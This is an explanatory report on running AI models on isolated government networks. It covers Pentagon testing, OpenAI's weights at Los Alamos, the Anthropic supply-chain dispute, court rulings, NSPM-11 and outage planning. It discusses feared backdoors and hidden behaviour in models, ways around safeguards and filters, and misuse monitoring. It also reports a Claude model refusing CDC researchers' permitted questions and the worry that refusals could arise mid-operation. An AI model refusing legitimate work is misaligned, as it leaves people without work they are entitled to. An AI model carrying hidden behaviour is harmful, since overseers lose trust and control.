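On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in a lawsuit brought by Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department tests the company's Claude models. The department and outside cloud providers run security tests and evaluations on each new model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Much of this account comes from the company's statements, which the government did not rebut.

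Every update repeats the whole process. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace it. The inference software can be patched, but each patch has to cross the air gap in the same way.

### What isolation protects and what it costs

An air gap works like an egress limit of zero against a thief on the internet. It also prevents the developer, and anyone who breaks into the developer's systems, from seeing prompts. But it doesn't separate the model from people with accounts on the classified network, and an insider may be able to carry a drive out. Nor does isolation protect against changes made to the model before it arrived.

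One disadvantage of an isolated network is that its users work with older versions of models. If a developer releases a new model every three months, and approval, transfer and testing take two months, users have the previous version for two months out of every three. If the process takes longer than three months, they never have the newest one.

Patches also reach isolated networks late. Tests of classified systems with Anthropic's Mythos model showed that the flaws these patches fix are as real there as on connected networks. A flaw in inference software is harder to reach on an isolated network, but an intruder or disloyal employee already inside may have weeks to exploit it before the patch arrives.

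The developer also can't watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes combining safeguards in the company's Fable 5 model with monitoring that can detect and shut down attacks. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Monitoring is much weaker for Claude Gov, its model for national security customers. A program records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores, so they go unread unless someone at the agency reads them.

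An agency that isolates a model therefore needs its own staff to study new ways of getting around the model's restrictions, test them on its copy and block the ones that work. The developer does this for its online customers.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, runs a closed model on its own supercomputer, Venado. The arrangement took seven months to set up:

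- On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would install o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).
- In May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of its o3 model. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, describes the delivery in a passage that van der Weij quotes.
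- In August, by the same account, the laboratory moved Venado onto a secure network so that staff could use it for weapons research.
- On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the machine in its new classified setting.

The briefcases arrived before the machine moved to the secure network, so the laboratory probably did not need them to get OpenAI's weights across an air gap. They were presumably meant mainly to protect the weights from theft in transit.

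Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine a processor and a GPU. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it. The planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and developing protections against biological threats. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's announcement, so o3 was no longer the company's newest model.

Once the weights are on a government machine, the developer depends on the people who run it. Today's hardware protections do not reliably keep secrets from a machine's owner, so OpenAI has to trust the laboratory's guards, its vetted staff and the agreement between the two organizations. A weapons laboratory is better equipped to protect the weights than almost any other customer. A developer would probably be unwise to accept the same terms from a small agency with one administrator.

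The laboratory now depends on OpenAI too. Gary Grider, who works on its supercomputers, told Keating he was surprised by how fast people came to rely on the model. If OpenAI ended the arrangement, the installed copy could in principle keep working, but the three laboratories would need a new agreement to get a better model.

### Top-secret clouds and air-gapped products

Few agencies have a supercomputer, so cloud companies offer cloud regions that connect only to classified networks, or smaller versions of their clouds that customers install themselves.

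Amazon opened its first Top Secret region for US intelligence agencies in 2014. In May 2024, Microsoft gave those agencies OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read secret files but did not learn from them. This keeps one analyst's questions out of another's answers. Such a leak would be a serious problem on a network where people are cleared for different programmes.

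Cleared employees of the cloud company usually run this kind of region. The agency gets experienced operators but has to treat them as insiders. The agency also shares the region with other agencies, so a mistake in separating customers could expose one agency's prompts to another.

Google's air-gapped product is a set of servers and software that a customer can run in its own building without ever connecting to Google. It can run Gemini models. In November 2025, NATO's communications agency signed a contract to use it at the alliance's analysis and training centre in Poland. The agency gets an isolated system without building its own cloud, but it still relies on an American company for new versions.

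That reliance matters more abroad than in the United States, where an agency and its supplier answer to the same government. A foreign customer can own and guard the servers and employ every administrator, but still lose its updates because of a US government decision.

### GenAI.mil and the agreements of May 2026

The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, opened a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025. The platform is secure but unclassified, so it is not air-gapped. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, sending tens of millions of prompts. That is an average of fewer than 80 prompts per person.

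On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to bring their AI to classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for Secret information, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

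The announcement came at the start of the work. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details. The department did not say when the models would be available or how much it would pay.

The eight companies also supply different things, so they cannot all replace one another as sources of a model. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described them as a mixture of open-source providers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the defense secretary that Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released a model by early July (Warren (2026)). An office that lost one supplier might find only two or three others with a comparable model ready to use.

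Warren asked for the full contracts by 20 July and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. She also asked what testing the department does to compare models for a particular task, noting that it had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success. The GenAI.mil usage figures are weak evidence of the quality of the answers and no evidence of security.

### What control the developer keeps

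The developer's power over a model depends on how it delivers the model:

| | Ordinary online service | Developer's service in a classified cloud | Closed model handed over | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see prompts? | Yes, unless the contract or design prevents it | Its cleared staff may | No | No |
| Can it change the model? | At any time | Yes, subject to the customer's approval process | Only by offering a new version | Only by offering a new version |
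| Can it stop the model? | Yes | Possibly, by withdrawing its service | No | No |
| How can it limit use? | Training, filters, monitoring and closing accounts | Training, filters, cleared staff and contract | Training and contract | Training and licence |

Training appears in every column because it changes the weights. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, it will still refuse them on an air-gapped network. A customer with the weights can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, but that takes skill and may change other behaviour.

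Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a closed model, to the Defense Department through partner companies and in practice handed it over. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model once it was deployed, and could not see the department's prompts. Anthropic's usage policy was a contract term that it had no technical means of enforcing.

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published on 28 February, describes a different arrangement. OpenAI would supply its models only through a cloud, run and update the filters itself, and have security-cleared staff take part in the work. The company said this would let it check that nobody used its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. It would not put models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as drones.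 OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke it.

On paper, this gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, because a company that runs the filters can block a request. A company that has handed over its model can only complain about a breach after learning of it. But the filters are also another component that can fail during an operation, and OpenAI's cleared staff are more insiders for the department to vet. It is unclear how much of the arrangement survived in the May agreement, and Warren asked the department about this.

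### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

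Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without a person, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

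The department's main argument was about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

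A limit that the company can waive by phone is a bad design, because a commander cannot wait for an answer in the middle of an operation. A limit without exceptions, known in advance, is much easier to plan around. For example, the department could use Claude for intelligence analysis and another supplier's model, or none, for weapons.

The talks failed. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

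In his supporting memorandum, Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He also mentioned "drift", in which a model gets worse as it takes in new data. The California court found no evidence for these technical claims. Deployed models are static, so they do not drift by themselves, and the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had access to them.

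### Two courts and one model

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results on the same facts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the department had acted unlawfully. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

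On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access after deployment. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges accepted that the department could reasonably fear that a refusal during an operation would cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

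Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable there. The incident shows that an agency can get the wrong version of a model for its work, and that it can find this out only by testing the model or by having a request refused.

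Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to supply updates. On an isolated network, this concern is weaker than it sounds, because the department has to transfer and test any new version itself and can keep the old one. Trained-in refusals are a better argument, because an air gap does not remove them.

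Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers said models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them. The lawyers are right that no test can rule out hidden behaviour, but this is true of every large model, including those of the eight companies. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so choosing between them is a judgement about whom to trust.

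Ordinary refusals are much easier to test for than a deliberate backdoor. Suppose that the department gives a model 2,000 prompts from realistic operations and it refuses none. If the true refusal rate were 0.15%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

(1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The department could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.15% for prompts like those it had tried, but it would know much less about kinds of operation that nobody had thought to include in the test.

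Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not ruled on the request, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's injunction protects the company's other government work.

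On the same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the department no longer used Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those restrictions are broader than the two that the California ruling describes as the cause of the breakdown.

### The rule that no company may switch off a model

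On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can do any of the following to an AI system that US forces depend on:

- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

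The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, has linked this rule to the dispute with Anthropic, according to Fudan University. The rule fits that case poorly because Anthropic had no way to do any of these things to a deployed copy of Claude Gov. It applies more directly to models that a developer runs as a service, where filters like OpenAI's are meant to prevent some uses.

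Whether such filters break the rule depends on what the memorandum's wording about approval covers. It could apply only to modifying a system or to everything on the list. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well. On that reading, a developer may run filters that the government has approved but may not tighten them without further approval.

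This creates a problem when a filter needs an urgent fix. If OpenAI discovers a way to get round its filters, it will want to fix them at once, but the department will want to test the change first. A contract could settle this in advance by allowing emergency changes that the department can reverse immediately.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as continuing operations or testing. Under the memorandum, agencies should also approve new models from several suppliers faster, so that national security staff do not have to use older models than the public does.

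Another provision calls for exchanges through which agencies can share models across separate secure networks. One agency could then test a model once and pass it to the others, which would save much repeated work. But an altered model in the exchange would reach all of them, so each receiving agency should still check the hashes and run its own test questions.

### Nineteen days without two models

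A week after the memorandum, the government itself caused the kind of interruption that it was meant to prevent.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required a licence before the company could export them or give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day to make sure it complied, but its other models kept working.

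Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

The government later let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and then lifted the controls altogether, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An agency that aims for 99% availability allows itself 3.65 days of interruption a year:

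19 days ÷ 3.65 days a year ≈ 5.2 years' allowance

The effect on an agency depended on where its model ran. Anyone who used Fable through Anthropic's online service lost access immediately, including US citizens, whom the order did not target. A copy on an isolated government network would have kept running because the developer cannot stop it, but the agency would still have needed legal advice if any foreign staff could use it. A foreign government with its own copy might have been able to keep it but not to get a new version without a licence.

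The February ban was an even harsher test for civilian agencies. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration removed Claude from a platform it runs for other agencies. On 2 March, the health department told its staff to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, but it should already have had a list of those dependencies.

Government orders, rather than companies withdrawing their models, caused both of this year's interruptions. NSPM-11 restricts companies and adversaries, so it would not have prevented either one. An agency that plans only for a hostile supplier is overlooking the cause of both, although two cases are too few to predict the next one.

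### Keeping a model available

Agencies have four main ways to prepare, and each creates a new security problem:

| Remedy | What it helps with | When it fails | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrowed copy | A developer that closes down or ends its service | The copy is old, or the agency has no machines ready for it | One more copy of the weights, and keys to guard |
| Contract terms | Sudden price rises, withdrawals or changes | The supplier breaks the contract, or the law forbids it to continue | Little by themselves, but promises of access may let in more of the supplier's staff |
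| Several suppliers | The loss of any one supplier | One order or fault affects them all | More software, staff and copies to check |
| Open-weight model | Withdrawal by the developer | The model is too weak for the work, or a rule forbids its use | The agency does all the patching and monitoring, and attackers can study the same weights |

With escrow, a neutral firm keeps an encrypted copy of the weights and releases it only under agreed conditions. The developer, the agency and the firm can each hold a share of the key, so that any two shares decrypt the weights. If the developer disappears, the agency and the firm can still recover the model. They could also decrypt it without good reason, so the developer has to trust them not to.

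To run an escrowed model the size of Trinity Large, the agency would need eight suitable GPUs, the right inference software and staff who have practised the installation, as well as the file itself. The escrow firm also needs each new version, or the agency will recover an outdated model. The developer of a very valuable model may refuse escrow altogether, because a thief could target whichever copy is least secure.

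Contract terms cost less. An agency can ask for a year's notice before a model is withdrawn, the right to keep an installed version, a ban on remote changes, and a list from the developer of every request the model will refuse. These terms wouldn't have helped on 12 June, because a contract can't override an export-control order.

Using several suppliers is the Pentagon's declared policy. Michael said in May that relying on one partner was "irresponsible". Suppose that each supplier has a 10% chance of a long interruption in a year, and a 2% chance of a breach that exposes the agency's prompts. With two independent suppliers that both handle the same work:

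chance that both have a long interruption = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − 0.02)² ≈ 4%

The second supplier makes a complete loss of service ten times less likely and a breach about twice as likely. With eight suppliers, the chance of at least one breach would be about 15%. An agency can avoid much of the added breach risk by keeping the second model installed and tested but sending it no real prompts until the first one fails. The figures assume that the suppliers fail independently, which is doubtful if they rent the same cloud or a new law covers all of them.

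Switching models also takes preparation. A system prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and the agency's test questions need approved answers for both. Staff should practise the switch at least once during normal operations.

An open-weight model gives the best protection against withdrawal. Once the agency has a verified copy, neither the developer nor a court can remove it from the machine, though the agency's own government can still order the agency to stop using it. The weights are public, so the developer has no secret to protect from the agency's administrators. The disadvantage is quality, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an intelligence service may not be allowed to use them, or may not want to.

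For work that has to continue, an agency could run the best closed model it can get and keep an American open-weight model on the same isolated network as a reserve. The reserve model will do some tasks worse, so the agency should decide beforehand which tasks the reserve would take over and which would go back to people. The reserve model also needs patches and regular tests, even in years when nobody uses it.
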